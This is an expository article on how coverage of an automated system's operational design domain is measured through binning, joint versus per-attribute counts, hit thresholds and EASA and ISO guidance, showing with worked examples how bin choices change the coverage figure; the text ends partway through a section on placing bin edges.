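# Discretization, binning and the curse of dimensionality in measuring domain coverage

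## Operational design domains, bins and the coverage ratio

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a driverless shuttle, that might mean one fixed route through a town centre, in daylight, with light rain at most and at speeds below 30 km/h. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, it might mean a range of altitudes, closing speeds and angles of approach. The system should hand control to a human or bring itself to a safe state when it is outside its domain. Its makers have to show that it works within the domain, and their evidence often includes a coverage figure, which is the percentage of the domain that their tests or training data have reached.

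Calculating a coverage percentage requires something to count. Rain, sunlight and speed vary continuously, so someone must first divide them into intervals, and the percentage depends on the intervals chosen.

### Who writes an ODD, and what is in it

The term "operational design domain" became established in road transport. According to DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a methods paper from the French transport ministry, the US Department of Transportation defined it in 2016. SAE International, an association of engineers, then built on that definition in J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation. SAE's definition covers restrictions on weather and other environmental conditions, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

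ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, turns this into a scheme that developers can fill in. It applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, which drive themselves only under some conditions. (A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its domain has no limits.) ISO makes the developer responsible for writing the ODD, and recommends that the developer compare it with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment. A city council buying a self-driving bus service can also write an ODD into its procurement documents, to specify the streets and weather the service has to handle. A manufacturer writes one to state what its vehicle can and cannot do, and uses it as the basis for its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

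Each listed condition is an attribute. ISO sorts attributes into three groups: scenery (roads, junctions, signs and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, light, wireless connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Anyone who specifies an attribute must also give an objective measure for it. For example, a developer whose car can handle only light rain should specify rainfall "below 2.5 mm/h".

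Many of these entries go back to *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883. BSI (2025), the British standards body, reissued it as guidance for using the ISO standard. The 2020 text gives rainfall in millimetres per hour, the height of the sun as a range of degrees above the horizon and wind in metres per second. One of its sample checklists allows motorways but not minor roads. It requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and allows asphalt and concrete but not cobblestones or gravel. Attributes can also depend on one another. In an example from ISO, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain.

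The published lists differ in how they treat speed. DGITM groups its attributes under static road features, visibility, signalling, grip and traffic, and describes the list as provisional and incomplete. It argues that speed is a capability of the system and not primarily a descriptor of the ODD, since the vehicle must obey the stricter of the traffic rules and its own domain. Khastgir makes the vehicle's speed a required attribute. Khastgir's choice is more practical for measuring coverage, because a tester checking whether a car stops in time on a wet road has to vary its speed, however speed is classified.

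Software can now read such lists too. ASAM (2025) is an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for automotive development and testing. In April 2025 it released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD. OpenODD is a data model with exchange formats for ODDs, from spreadsheets to the scenario language engineers use to describe simulated tests.

### Why a continuous attribute needs bins

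Mathematically, an ODD is a region in a space with one axis for each attribute. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Road type has three values in this example (motorway, regional, rural) and the presence of pedestrians has two, which makes six combinations. The ODD admits one of them, so a tester would need to try only that one. Speed, however, is a real number, and including it makes the set of permitted conditions infinite. The three written statements are still enough to decide whether any given moment of driving lies inside the domain, but they don't provide a finite total to divide by when calculating coverage.

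There are infinitely many speeds between 40 and 41 km/h. A million tests, each at a constant speed, cover at most a million of them, which is a share of zero. A single test that accelerates smoothly from standstill passes through every speed up to its maximum, but only in the rain and light present at the time.

Instruments round their readings, which already divides each continuous range into a finite number of values. But the divisions are too fine for anyone to test every combination. Suppose that sensors record speed from 0 to 120 km/h, the sun's elevation from 0 to 90 degrees and rain from 0 to 100 mm/h, each in steps of 0.1. The three attributes then have 1,201, 901 and 1,001 possible readings, which combine in more than a billion ways.

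Testers group the values of an attribute into bins, which are intervals whose values they count as the same. *Methodology for Biasing Random Simulation for Rapid Coverage of Corner Cases* (2021), a paper on testing analog circuits, defines a bin as a non-empty convex subset of the real numbers. "Convex" means that the bin has no gaps, so a bin that contains 45 and 55 km/h also contains every speed between them. The bins of one attribute should also fill its whole range without overlapping, so that each value falls into exactly one. In a typical example from ASAM's *Coverage*, a chapter of the standard for the scenario language OpenSCENARIO, the tester declares a speed range of 10 to 130 km/h and a step of 10, which gives 12 bins. The tester can also list the edges by hand and make the bins as uneven as necessary.

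### An example with three attributes

For example, a self-driving car might operate by day at up to 120 km/h, in rain of up to 100 mm/h. Its developers might choose the following bins.

| Attribute | Number of bins | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Rain intensity (mm/h) | 4 | 0–2.5; 2.5–7.6; 7.6–50; 50–100 |
| Sun elevation (degrees above the horizon) | 5 | 0–10; 10–20; 20–40; 40–60; 60–90 |
| Speed (km/h) | 6 | 0–20; 20–40; 40–60; 60–80; 80–100; 100–120 |

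The rain edges are Khastgir's suggested limits for light, moderate, heavy and violent rain. His fifth class, the cloudburst above 100 mm/h, lies outside this car's domain, and the first bin covers both dry roads and drizzle. Khastgir lets stakeholders classify rain differently. The edges for sun and speed are only plausible choices. The sun bins are narrower near the horizon because a low sun causes most of the glare.

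Binning needs a rule for values that fall exactly on an edge. Foretellix, which makes software for testing automated vehicles, includes the lower edge of each bin and excludes the upper one, so a test at exactly 40 km/h belongs to the bin 40–60. The example follows the same rule, except that the last bin of each attribute also includes its upper edge, so that a test at exactly 120 km/h is counted.

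A cell is a combination of one bin from each attribute. For example, heavy rain (7.6–50 mm/h), a sun elevation of 10 to 20 degrees and a speed of 80 to 100 km/h make one cell. There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells, and every test of the car at a fixed rain intensity, sun elevation and speed belongs to exactly one.

The hit threshold is the number of tests a cell needs before it counts as covered. ASAM lets the user set it for each item, and mentions a goal of trying every combination at least 50 times in street driving. The example car needs at least 120 tests to cover all its cells with a threshold of 1, and at least 6,000 with a threshold of 50. A test in a cell counts as a hit whatever its outcome. OpenSCENARIO has a separate command for recording how well the car performed.

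The coverage ratio then follows by division:

coverage ratio = number of covered cells / (B1 × B2 × ... × Bn)

Here n is the number of attributes, B1 is the number of bins for the first attribute, B2 the number for the second, and so on. If the tests reach the hit threshold in 30 of the 120 cells, the ratio is 30/120, or 25%. A thousand runs that all land in the same cell give a ratio of only 1/120, which is under 1%. The denominator is the full product only if every cell has to be covered; developers who exclude impossible combinations divide by a smaller number. ASAM describes the same division, but its specification does not cover how to calculate the grade, so toolmakers can decide the details themselves.

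### One attribute at a time, or all together

There are two ways to apply this count to the same tests, and they can give very different results. Per-attribute coverage is the share of bins that the tests cover when each attribute is looked at alone. Joint coverage is the share of cells they cover when all attributes are taken together. Suppose the developers run these six tests, with a hit threshold of 1:

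| Test | Rain (mm/h) | Sun elevation (degrees) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| 5 | 1 | 75 | 90 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 110 |

Together, the six tests hit all four rain bins, all five sun bins and all six speed bins, so per-attribute coverage is 15/15, or 100%. But they occupy only six of the 120 cells, the most that six tests can, so joint coverage is 5%. A developer could truthfully report either figure as "coverage".

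The untested cases are combinations of conditions. The only test in violent rain took place at 70 km/h with the sun well above the horizon. No test combined heavy or violent rain with a sun below 10 degrees, although spray and glare together might well blind a camera that works in either alone. Khastgir similarly advises developers to consider weather attributes in combination, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze.

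Full joint coverage guarantees full per-attribute coverage, since tests that fill every cell also visit every bin. The reverse is not true, as the six tests show. Missing one bin also lowers the maximum joint coverage more than the maximum per-attribute coverage. If the developers never test in violent rain, they can still reach 14 of 15 bins, or 93%, but they miss the 30 cells that include violent rain, so joint coverage cannot exceed 90/120, or 75%.

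### Scenarios, data and the origins of the count

The cells can also contain test scenarios or labelled recordings instead of test drives. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios, most of which may run in simulation, with the ODD to analyse how much of the test space they cover. In its earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM collected the needs of future users. For example, a data scientist has to find out which aspects of an ODD a scenario library covers, and an annotator needs the same information about labelled recordings.

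The procedure for datasets is nearly identical. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) puts similar values of a continuous attribute into buckets, then counts the records that match a pattern. A pattern can leave attributes open, as in "violent rain, any sun, any speed". The paper calls this raw count "coverage", so getting a percentage requires adding a threshold and dividing. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), which applies coverage measures from software testing to machine learning, also requires a finite set of values for every continuous factor. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) builds its domain for image classifiers as a product of separate dimensions, so the domain grows exponentially as dimensions are added.

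This way of counting is older than automated driving, and software testers call it equivalence partitioning. In ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic curriculum of an international certification board for testers, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should process in the same way. In a web shop that charges postage on orders under 50 euros, orders below and above that limit form two such groups. If one value from a group exposes a defect, any other value from it should too, so one test per group is enough. Coverage is the number of groups with at least one test, divided by the number of groups the tester identified. When a program has several inputs, the simplest criterion is "Each Choice" coverage, which is the same as per-attribute coverage. It requires testing every group of every input at least once, regardless of combinations. Joint coverage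 corresponds to ISTQB's decision tables, where the tester counts combinations of conditions.

The car industry already had a tool of this kind, the classification tree method, in which a tester splits each input into classes and combines the classes into test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the method as widely used in the industry but considers an ODD too complex for tree-like structures.

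The vocabulary of bins and hits comes from chip design, where engineers simulate a circuit before manufacture and need to know which situations the simulation has exercised. Accellera, a standards body for chip design, defined coverage constructs in a proposal for SystemVerilog, a language for describing and checking hardware. They included named bins, a minimum number of hits per bin (1 by default) and "cross coverage", which counts every combination of the bins of several variables. In one example, crossing a variable with 16 bins and another with 10 gives 160 combinations. These constructs are now part of the IEEE 1800 standard, the language's reference manual, to which *A Practical Look @ SystemVerilog Coverage* refers readers. ASAM's scenario language has close equivalents of named bins, minimum hits and cross coverage.

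This kind of counting is easier for a digital circuit than for a road. A four-bit signal has 16 possible values, so an engineer can give each one its own bin. Speed has no natural list of separate values. If an OpenSCENARIO user sets no bins for a large numeric quantity, ASAM describes five default bins: the minimum, the maximum, and low, medium and high ranges between them.

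## What a coverage percentage claims and what safety rules ask of it

Suppose the developers of the example car test it in all 120 cells and report 100% coverage. A regulator would like to conclude that the car behaves acceptably across its whole ODD. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Every required cell holds enough tests.
2. The car passed those tests.
3. A pass at the tested points holds across the rest of the cell.
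4. The attributes include everything that matters to the car's behaviour.
5. The tests resemble real operation.

The coverage ratio is evidence only for the first premise. It depends only on how many cells reach the hit threshold and how many are required to. A car that crashed in all 120 tests would score the same 100% as a car that drove them all perfectly.

Any of the other premises can be false even when coverage is complete. The car might brake in time at 45 km/h and too late at 58, although both speeds fall in the same bin. It might pass in every cell on new tyres but skid on worn ones, because tyre wear isn't one of the three attributes. These cases raise the questions of when one passed test can stand for a whole bin and how developers can notice a factor they never listed.

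### Whether the car passed, and what a pass is worth

To judge whether the car passed, a regulator needs the test results as well as the coverage figure, and a definition of "pass" that the developers fixed in advance. Even then, one pass per cell is weak evidence when the outcome varies from run to run. Suppose that in ten cells the car would fail one drive in ten, depending on what the surrounding traffic does. If the developers test each of those cells once, the chance that the car passes all ten tests is 0.9^10, or about 35%. They could then truthfully report full coverage and no failures.

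A test can also reach a fault without revealing it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an older model from software engineering. A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corrupted state reaches an observable output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition. The example car might misjudge distances in drizzle at 50 km/h and still pass its test there because the road ahead happened to be empty.

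### What a figure below 100% leaves open

At 95% coverage, the developers have covered 114 of the 120 cells and missed six. The six could be violent rain with the sun below 10 degrees, at each of the six speeds. Such conditions are rare but could be dangerous. The six could instead be dry or drizzly weather with the sun above 60 degrees, at each speed. In the tropics that is ordinary midday driving, so the gap would affect far more trips, though probably easy ones. Some missing cells might be harmless because the car can never enter them, for instance if its software always slows down in violent rain.

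All of these gaps produce the same 95%, so the figure doesn't show whether the missing 5% is harmless, frequent or dangerous. It also doesn't mean that 95% of driving time is covered, because a car encounters some cells far more often than others.

The car may also perform worse in the missing cells than in the others. Testers usually reach common and convenient conditions first, so the cells they leave until last tend to be rare, expensive to stage or risky. A perfect record in 114 cells is therefore weak evidence about the other six. A regulator needs the list of missing cells, which the developers must already have to calculate the percentage.

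### Completeness and representativeness

The premise that tests resemble operation has two parts. First, each test should be realistic. Simulated rain that doesn't blur the camera image the way real rain does is a poor substitute, however many cells it fills. Second, the mix of tests should match the mix of conditions in use. The coverage ratio doesn't measure this match, because it gives every cell the same weight.

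Aviation guidance sets separate requirements for the completeness and the representativeness of data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines data as complete if they span the combinations in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes.

A dataset can easily have either property without the other. Suppose the car's developers can collect 12,000 recordings, and violent rain makes up one thousandth of real driving. If they sample in proportion to real driving, they get about 12 recordings in violent rain. Twelve recordings can fill at most 12 of the 30 violent-rain cells, so at least 18 stay empty and joint coverage cannot exceed 102/120, or 85%. If they collect 100 recordings per cell instead, coverage reaches 100%, but a quarter of the data shows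 violent rain, 250 times its share of real driving.

The mix affects any average computed from the dataset. If the car fails on a tenth of the violent-rain recordings and on nothing else, its failure rate would be 2.5% on the evenly spread dataset but 0.01% in real driving. The developers can correct for this by weighting the results by exposure, or keep two datasets, one to look for weak spots and one to estimate how often the car will fail.

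Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and completeness second, and repeat the loop until the data satisfy both. They argue that adding data to repair the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check, but new recordings can't empty a cell that already holds enough. The greater problem seems to be that recordings added to fill an empty cell shift the distribution, so the representativeness check needs repeating. They also check representativeness one parameter at a time, so a dataset with the right shares of heavy rain and low sun would pass even if the two never occurred together.

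### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a human, and level 2 systems work with one as a team. The paper lists numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. For many objectives it also gives an "anticipated" means of compliance, a way the applicant might show that it has met the objective.

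EASA doesn't set out the five premises, but its objectives address each of them separately:

| Premise | What the applicant should do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Every required cell holds enough tests | Assess the completeness of the data; evaluate the model on all pairs of ODD parameters | DM-07, DM-08, LM-16 |
| The system passed | Measure performance on the test data and check it against the requirements | LM-09, LM-10 |
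| A pass holds across the cell | Check that the model stays stable under disturbances such as sensor noise; give bounds on its performance on unseen data | LM-12, LM-04 |
| The attributes include everything that matters | Have experts review the ODD parameters, their ranges and their dependencies; reassess the ODD at the end | DA-07, DM-08 |
| The tests resemble operation | Check that the data follow the right distribution | DM-07, DM-08 |

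An applicant that reported only a coverage percentage would therefore leave most of the guidance unanswered.

Objective DM-07 contains the closest thing to a formula for coverage. As one example of how to assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each. These boxes are the cells of the running example. EASA bases the number of subdivisions along each dimension on "the granularity required for the associated operating parameter", but doesn't say what granularity any parameter requires or how many points a box needs. The example car's developers could use 4, 5 and 6 subdivisions and get 120 boxes, or double each number and get 960. Both grids are consistent with EASA's text, but the same recordings would generally yield different coverage percentages.

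EASA offers alternatives to counting boxes. One is principal component analysis, in which software reduces the data to the two or three dimensions along which they vary most, and an engineer checks the plot for clusters and empty patches. This avoids choosing bins, but the plot can hide an empty region of the full space when data from elsewhere project onto the same spot. EASA says applicants have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. It says one of the main difficulties is getting reliable information about how conditions are distributed in the ODD.

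To assess representativeness, EASA names standard statistical tests that compare a sample with a target distribution. These tests suit simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA says they may be too shallow for camera images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

DM-08 is a closing check in which the applicant verifies that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not specify that level. Under an earlier objective, DA-04, the applicant writes its own data quality requirements, including those for completeness and representativeness, and then verifies the data against them. The experts who review the ODD and the officials who judge the application must therefore ensure that these requirements are strict enough.

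LM-16 concerns the trained model. The activities EASA lists for completing the model's verification include an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". In the example, rain and sun give 20 combinations of bins, rain and speed give 24, and sun and speed give 30. The total is 74, compared with 120 cells for all three attributes together. This number also depends on bins that EASA doesn't specify.

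EASA's concept paper is open to interpretation on how much coverage it requires. In their paper on high-dimensional spaces, Stefani and colleagues write that the guidelines mandate complete coverage, and they require data in every combination of bins that remains after exclusions. In their other paper, they describe LM-16 as anticipating pairwise coverage. The weaker reading fits the text better, because EASA words its objectives with "should", asks for a "necessary" level of completeness and mentions pairs explicitly. A developer may have good reasons to test every combination, but the concept paper doesn't clearly require it.

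### The ForMuLA project

Before issuing this guidance, EASA tested some of these checks with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems. They published their joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. According to EASA's online summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project was mainly about formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. Its test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings on aircraft. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance.

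The completeness check in ForMuLA resembled the hypercube method. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the project divided the ODD into subspaces at a "required granularity" and checked that each contained enough examples. The report didn't specify the granularity. The demonstration combined two attributes that were already categorical, the mission pattern and the operating environment, so the engineers didn't have to divide a continuous range into bins. They judged the result by looking at a plot.

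To check representativeness, the project compared the durations of flight phases with the bell-shaped distributions that the ODD prescribed. Its main example was the chi-squared test, which sorts the data into bins and adds up, over all bins,

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

If the sum exceeds a critical value, the data fail. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project's engineers reported that the test could reject data that visually matched the target, and that small or empty bins made it less reliable.

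Very large datasets cause a different problem, because they can fail the test over a small mismatch. Suppose 90% of real driving takes place in the driest rain bin and 10% in the other three together, and the developers' recordings split 91% to 9%. With 1,000 recordings the sum is about 1.1, well below the critical value of 3.84 for two groups at the usual 5% significance level, so the data pass. With 100,000 recordings the sum is about 111 and the data fail, although the mismatch is still one percentage point. Stefani and colleagues found the test unsuitable for large datasets for this kind of reason, and turned to measures of the mismatch's size.

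One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and doesn't grow with the number of recordings if the proportions stay the same. Here it is about 0.0006. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but they stress that these are engineering guidelines, not regulatory limits. Their version of the measure also requires bins, so the choice of bins affects both the coverage ratio and the evidence for representativeness.

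### Rulemaking since the concept paper

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has since begun turning its approach into regulation. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the aim is to ensure trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications that could later extend to other areas of aviation.

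Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026, to bring this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving toward such domain-specific requirements in September 2026. Waller, an agency representative, also lists a third issue of the concept paper among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027 in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

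Much of the missing detail may come from industry. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is responsible for ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing machine-learning systems in aviation. EASA expects to refine its means of compliance as the committee makes progress. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, also studied representativeness, and EASA says the project's final report will support the rulemaking. In August 2026, however, Stefani and colleagues found that existing guidance still did not specify how to quantify completeness and representativeness or which metrics are adequate.

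### Road vehicles use the same words differently

Road-vehicle rules are built around scenarios, such as another car cutting in from the next lane. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, lists traffic scenarios for the assessment, as far as they are relevant to the vehicle's ODD. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international work on vehicle regulations, has proposed the New Assessment/Test Method, a general framework for testing automated driving. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this framework stresses both the coverage and the representativeness of scenarios. The European research project SUNRISE has built its own safety assurance framework on the UNECE method.

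The two industries use some of the same words differently. In de Gelder and colleagues' review, "coverage" means how well a set of scenarios spans the ODD, which an aviation engineer would call "completeness". In the review, "completeness" usually means that a single scenario description contains all the necessary information. A scenario that omits the other vehicle's speed is incomplete, even if the set it belongs to covers every cell. The review's closest term to aviation's "representativeness" is "exposure", the likelihood of encountering a scenario.

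The open questions are much the same as in aviation. De Gelder and colleagues cite one proposal that counts a set of scenario categories as complete "if all relevant driving situations are adequately captured", and note that it doesn't elaborate on "adequately". They also define coverage both as the extent to which scenarios address an ODD and as the adequacy of a testing effort. A percentage of cells can express the first, but adequacy would also require the other premises, so a manufacturer that uses the two definitions interchangeably is claiming more than its cell count supports.

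### Does coverage predict faults?

Coverage could still be a useful predictor even if it proves nothing by itself. Test sets with higher coverage might expose more faults, or systems tested on them might fail less often in service. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) provides some relevant evidence. It begins by criticizing ISO 21448, a car-industry safety standard, for requiring datasets to approximate the real world well without giving practical guidance on collecting them. In the paper's own process, engineers choose a data metric such as coverage, measure it and add data where it falls short, check whether the system does worse on the new data, and then repeat with another metric.

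Sahu and Carlan tried the process on two small systems. One recognises stop signs for a self-driving car, and the other marks the railway track in images from the front of a train. The track system was trained on 4,200 images, and they tested it on 1,000 others. They measured its performance by mean intersection over union. For each class of object, this is the number of pixels that both the system and the human annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The results are then averaged over the classes. A system that matched the annotators exactly would score 100%.

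One study measured coverage by counting pairs of labels. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs (99.7%), but the system scored only 57.68% on those images.

Sahu and Carlan chose the labels by hand. Their weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, but not foggy, so fog couldn't lower the coverage percentage. When they added synthetic fog to all the test images, the score fell to 43.87%. In the stop-sign system, the missing condition was snow. That system overlooked 3.33% of stop signs without snow and 32.6% with synthetic snow.

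These results show that a serious weakness can remain even when coverage is very high. They don't show that coverage predicts faults, or that filling gaps in coverage is an efficient way to find them. Fog and snow make images harder to read, so performance would probably have dropped whether or not those conditions had been missing from the data. Random pixel noise, which Sahu and Carlan added in a separate test unrelated to coverage, lowered the track system's score far more, from about 58% to under 5%. The process also counts a fall in performance as a sign of good test data, so any sufficiently difficult images would count as a success.

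A fairer test would compare test sets with high coverage to test sets with low coverage. Researchers could draw many sets of equal size from one large pool and count how many known faults each set exposes. The sets should be equal in size because larger ones tend to cover more cells and find more faults, so coverage could look like a good predictor only because it tracks the amount of testing.

### The case for coverage as a search for gaps

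Engineers who defend coverage mostly accept that it does not prove safety. Stefani and colleagues call their criterion "necessary but not sufficient". They say a covered cell shows that someone has tested the region, and that evidence about behaviour must come from elsewhere. They value the list of uncovered cells, which their software produces along with the percentage. Each entry gives a range for every parameter, so engineers can turn it directly into a new test, run it and measure coverage again.

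This is a strong defence because low coverage is much more informative than high coverage. The system may still have a fault in a covered cell, but an empty cell means that the developers have no direct test evidence for conditions in which they say the system works, and they should be able to explain why. In the earlier six-test example, a list of empty cells would have shown that nobody had tested heavy rain with a low sun.

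"Necessary" is slightly too strong, because a developer might justify an empty cell without testing it, for example with a mathematical proof that the system's output stays within safe limits throughout the cell. Such proofs are seldom practical yet for neural networks on a large scale. EASA considers formal methods promising but says they seem limited to local evaluations in current research. Most developers therefore need to test an empty cell or give a good argument that it is impossible or irrelevant.

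Like the percentage, the list of gaps misses any condition that nobody has named. The two missing pairs in Sahu and Carlan's railway data would have led an engineer to look for two kinds of image, neither of them foggy. Sahu and Carlan found the fog problem by asking which weather the labels had left out.

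## How bin widths, edges and hit thresholds change the figure

Developers can change a coverage percentage without running another test by making the bins wider or narrower, moving their edges, or changing the number of hits a cell needs to count as covered. Each of these also changes the list of uncovered cells, so a gap on one grid may not appear on another.

### Bin width

Suppose the example car's developers run 60 tests and choose the rain, sun and speed for each at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each attribute's bins have equal widths, so a test is equally likely to land in any cell.

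If there are M cells, one test misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/M. The probability that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/M)^N, so at least one of them hits it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N. Every cell has the same chance, so this is also the share of cells that the developers should expect to cover:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N

For 60 tests, the formula gives very different results on three grids:

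| Bins for rain, sun and speed | Cells | Expected number of covered cells | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 99.97% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 120 | 47.4 | 39.5% |
| 8, 10, 12 | 960 | 58.2 | 6.1% |

The tests cover more cells on the finest grid than on the middle one, but the denominator, the total number of cells, is eight times as large. Almost every test on the finest grid is already alone in its cell, so narrower bins could add only about two more covered cells, while the total would keep growing.

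On large grids, expected coverage depends almost entirely on the average number of tests per cell. An average of three random tests per cell gives about 95% coverage, so 120 cells need about 360 tests and 960 cells need about 2,900.

In practice, tests are rarely equally likely to land in every cell. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on generative models, uses the general formula for the expected number of covered cells. This is the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^N over all cells, where N is the number of tests and q is the probability that a test lands in a given cell. The sum is highest when all cells are equally likely. In the car's actual grid, the driest rain bin takes up 2.5% of the range from 0 to 100 mm/h, and the wettest takes up half. If the developers draw values uniformly from the full ranges, 60 tests cover about 39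 of the 120 cells on average, or 32.4%.

Splitting every bin into the same number of parts can never raise the percentage of bins covered. If each bin becomes two, the total doubles and the number of covered bins at most doubles. But splitting only some bins can raise the percentage. Suppose the tests cover 3 of 4 rain bins, or 75%, missing only violent rain. If the developers split the driest bin into dry roads and drizzle, and their tests include both, coverage rises to 4 of 5, or 80%. The split is reasonable, since dry and damp roads differ, but the increase comes from adding detail where tests were already plentiful.

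### Bin edges

Moving the bin edges can affect the coverage figure as much as changing the widths. Suppose one team tests the car at 38, 42, 78 and 82 km/h, and another at 25, 35, 55 and 75 km/h.

| Bin edges (km/h) | Tests at 38, 42, 78, 82 | Tests at 25, 35, 55, 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 20, 30, 50, 70, 90, 100 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The first set of edges puts 38 and 42 in different bins, and does the same to 78 and 82. The second set puts each pair in a single bin. As a result, the first team has better coverage than the second team under the first set of edges, but worse coverage under the second set. The extra bin in the second set explains only part of the drop in the first team's coverage. With four bins and edges at 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100, the first team still covers only 2 of the 4 bins, while the second team covers all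 of them.

A developer who chooses the bin edges after seeing the tests can raise the coverage figure even further. Tests at 38, 39, 40 and 41 km/h fill all four bins if the edges are at 20, 38.5, 39.5, 40.5 and 100. Any set of distinct values can reach 100% this way, even if it spans only a small part of the range.

### Hit threshold

A threshold of ten hits per cell makes coverage much harder to reach. Sixty tests can supply ten hits to at most six cells, so joint coverage on the 120-cell grid can't exceed 5%. With 600 random tests and equally likely cells, each cell gets five hits on average, so expected coverage is 99.3% at a threshold of one but only 3.1% at a threshold of ten.

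The calculation extends the earlier formula. A cell fails a threshold of k if it receives 0, 1, 2 or any other number of hits below k, so

expected coverage = 1 − Σ C(N, j) (1/M)^j (1 − 1/M)^(N−j), summed over j = 0 to k − 1.

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N tests hit the cell. At k = 1, only the term for zero hits remains, so the formula is the same as before. Developers who plan their tests need far fewer than those who rely on chance. If they aim ten tests at each cell, they reach 100% coverage with 1,200 tests.

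Real driving data show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios from drone footage of German motorways. They sorted the scenarios into 10 categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and attached up to 18 tags to each, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", which gives 180 combinations of category and tag.

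Their formula gives partial credit. If the threshold is 100 and a combination has 40 scenarios, it counts as 0.4 of a covered combination. Their published counts also allow a stricter calculation, in which a combination counts only when it reaches the threshold:

| Hit threshold | Combinations that reach it | Coverage without partial credit | Coverage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 of 180 | 100% | 100% |
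| 100 | 171 of 180 | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 140 of 180 | 77.8% | 88.2% |

Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, because the figure rises with every new scenario in a sparse combination. But it can hide the fact that no cell is adequately tested. If every cell has half the hits it needs, coverage is 50%. De Gelder and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, but suggest at least one scenario per combination, and more where accurate statistics require it.

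The developers also have to decide what counts as one hit. If a simulator records the car's state ten times a second, one second of driving at a steady speed in steady rain puts ten rows in the same bin. That second is enough to meet a threshold of ten if every row counts as a hit, but it contributes only one hit if the developers count drives. A threshold meant to guard against lucky passes should count separate drives, because consecutive rows of the same drive are nearly identical.

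### Ways to place the edges

The simplest method gives every bin the same width. Anyone can reproduce the edges from the range and the number of bins, and the test data don't influence them if the range comes from the ODD. But equal widths can suit some attributes badly. Four equal rain bins would each be 25 mm/h wide, so the first would contain dry roads, moderate rain and much of heavy rain. The six tests in the earlier example, which included rain at 1, 5, 20 and 70 mm/h, covered all four of Khastgir's classes but cover only two of these bins. Equal widths also give half of the grid to rain above 50 mm/h, which is rare.

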